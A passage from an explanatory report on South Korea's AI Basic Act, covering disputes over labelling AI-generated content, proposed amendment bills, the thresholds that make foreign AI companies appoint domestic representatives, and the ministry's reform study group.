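At the January roundtable, Jung Jieun of Kodit said that the criteria for AI's share in a work were unclear, and that it was extremely difficult to determine whether AI had edited part of a work or generated all of it. Lee Hoyoung of Toonsquare said that the lack of flexibility was causing confusion in education and content production, according to The Asia Business Daily.

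The objection about edited work is strong. Article 31 refers to output that generative AI "generated" and sets no minimum for AI's share of the work. If a photographer uses AI to correct the colours in a real photograph, labelling it as AI-generated would mislead viewers.

Ahn reports that Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party and 16 other lawmakers proposed a bill on 8 July 2026 to remove the labelling duty when AI only helps with simple editing, such as correcting colours or generating a background. Colour correction is easy to exempt, but a generated background can show a real person in a place they never visited, so the exemption would need a limit for realistic fakes.

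Jung's other complaint, that companies should not be responsible when users remove watermarks, is less convincing as a reading of the Act. Article 31 requires the company to mark its output but does not expressly require it to keep the mark there after a user downloads the file. Confirming this in the guidelines would help companies that worry about it.

But users can weaken the rule by cropping out visible labels. The Act does not regulate users, who make most deepfakes, according to Park. Park would drop the requirement for visible watermarks and have developers and platforms cooperate on invisible ones. Platforms would need to be able to detect these marks, and Park acknowledges that the technology is still maturing.

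On 26 July, Ahn Cheol-soo of the opposition People Power Party proposed a bill with a different solution. AI developers would add machine-readable marks, and companies that build services on their models would add labels that people can recognise. The bill responds to Lee Hoyoung's complaint about blurred roles. A startup that uses another company's image model would not have to do the technical work of watermarking, but it might lose its current option of relying mainly on an invisible mark.

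Neither bill had passed by 7 August, when two of the nine recent amendment bills were open for public comment and the other seven were with the science committee. The amendment that passed in October concerned training data, so both labelling objections appear unresolved.

The Federation of Korean Industries has raised a further problem with the definition of generative AI, which covers systems that produce output by imitating the structure and characteristics of their input data. The Federation fears that the wording could include AI that predicts scores or probabilities, Busan Ilbo reported. The loan startup might then have to label each credit score as AI-generated, even if a loan officer made every decision. The Federation would limit the definition to AI intended to create content such as text, pictures and video.

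### Domestic representatives

Article 36 applies to AI companies with no address or place of business in South Korea. Such a company must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of these thresholds in the decree:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year.

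A foreign company that the ministry has fined for ignoring a corrective order must also appoint a domestic representative, whatever its size. The representative submits safety results for very large models, asks the ministry to confirm high-impact status and supports the company's high-impact measures.

The ministry had large foreign companies in mind for the domestic representative rule. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* named OpenAI and Google as examples when officials explained the planned rule. According to Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act*, the thresholds for total revenue and users resemble those in South Korea's privacy law, while the AI revenue threshold is new.

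South Korean startups do not seem to have asked for any change to this rule. It is not among the five concerns in Startup Alliance's report, and no published statement by Korea Startup Forum mentions it. A startup with an office in Seoul is exempt even if it has two million daily users.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the US think tank that Hwang Jeonga had cited, made the clearest request for a change. Its *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) recommended removing the revenue and user thresholds from Article 36. This would have helped foreign companies but would not have directly affected startups based in South Korea.

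Smaller foreign companies have more reason to complain. The International Trade Administration converts the sales threshold of ten billion won to about US$6.6 million, which a young AI company can reach quickly. The published summaries do not limit the threshold to sales in South Korea, so a foreign startup with few Korean customers might have to appoint a representative. A startup founded by South Koreans but incorporated abroad could face the same rule if it had no office in South Korea.

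### The ministry's study group

In late March 2026, the ministry set up a study group of about 50 people to consider changes to the Act, with separate panels for legal scholars, industry and civil society. In September, a smaller working group began turning the study group's discussions into draft articles, ZDNet Korea reported. It is also considering the main issues in the bills before the Assembly. The ministry planned to pursue the reform in the fourth quarter, after consulting other agencies.

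According to Park, the presidential AI committee had already told the ministry that the Act should protect the people AI affects, with better transparency rules and a clearer division of duties among developers, distributors and the organisations that use their systems. The changes that took effect on 21 July dealt mainly with public purchasing and support for people who have difficulty using AI, so they left these issues unresolved.

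The Federation's 19 proposals are requests to the ministry, which would have to amend the Act, the decree or its guidelines to adopt them. An official at the National Information Society Agency, which runs the working group, told ZDNet Korea that the group may draft two or more versions of an article where members sharply disagree.
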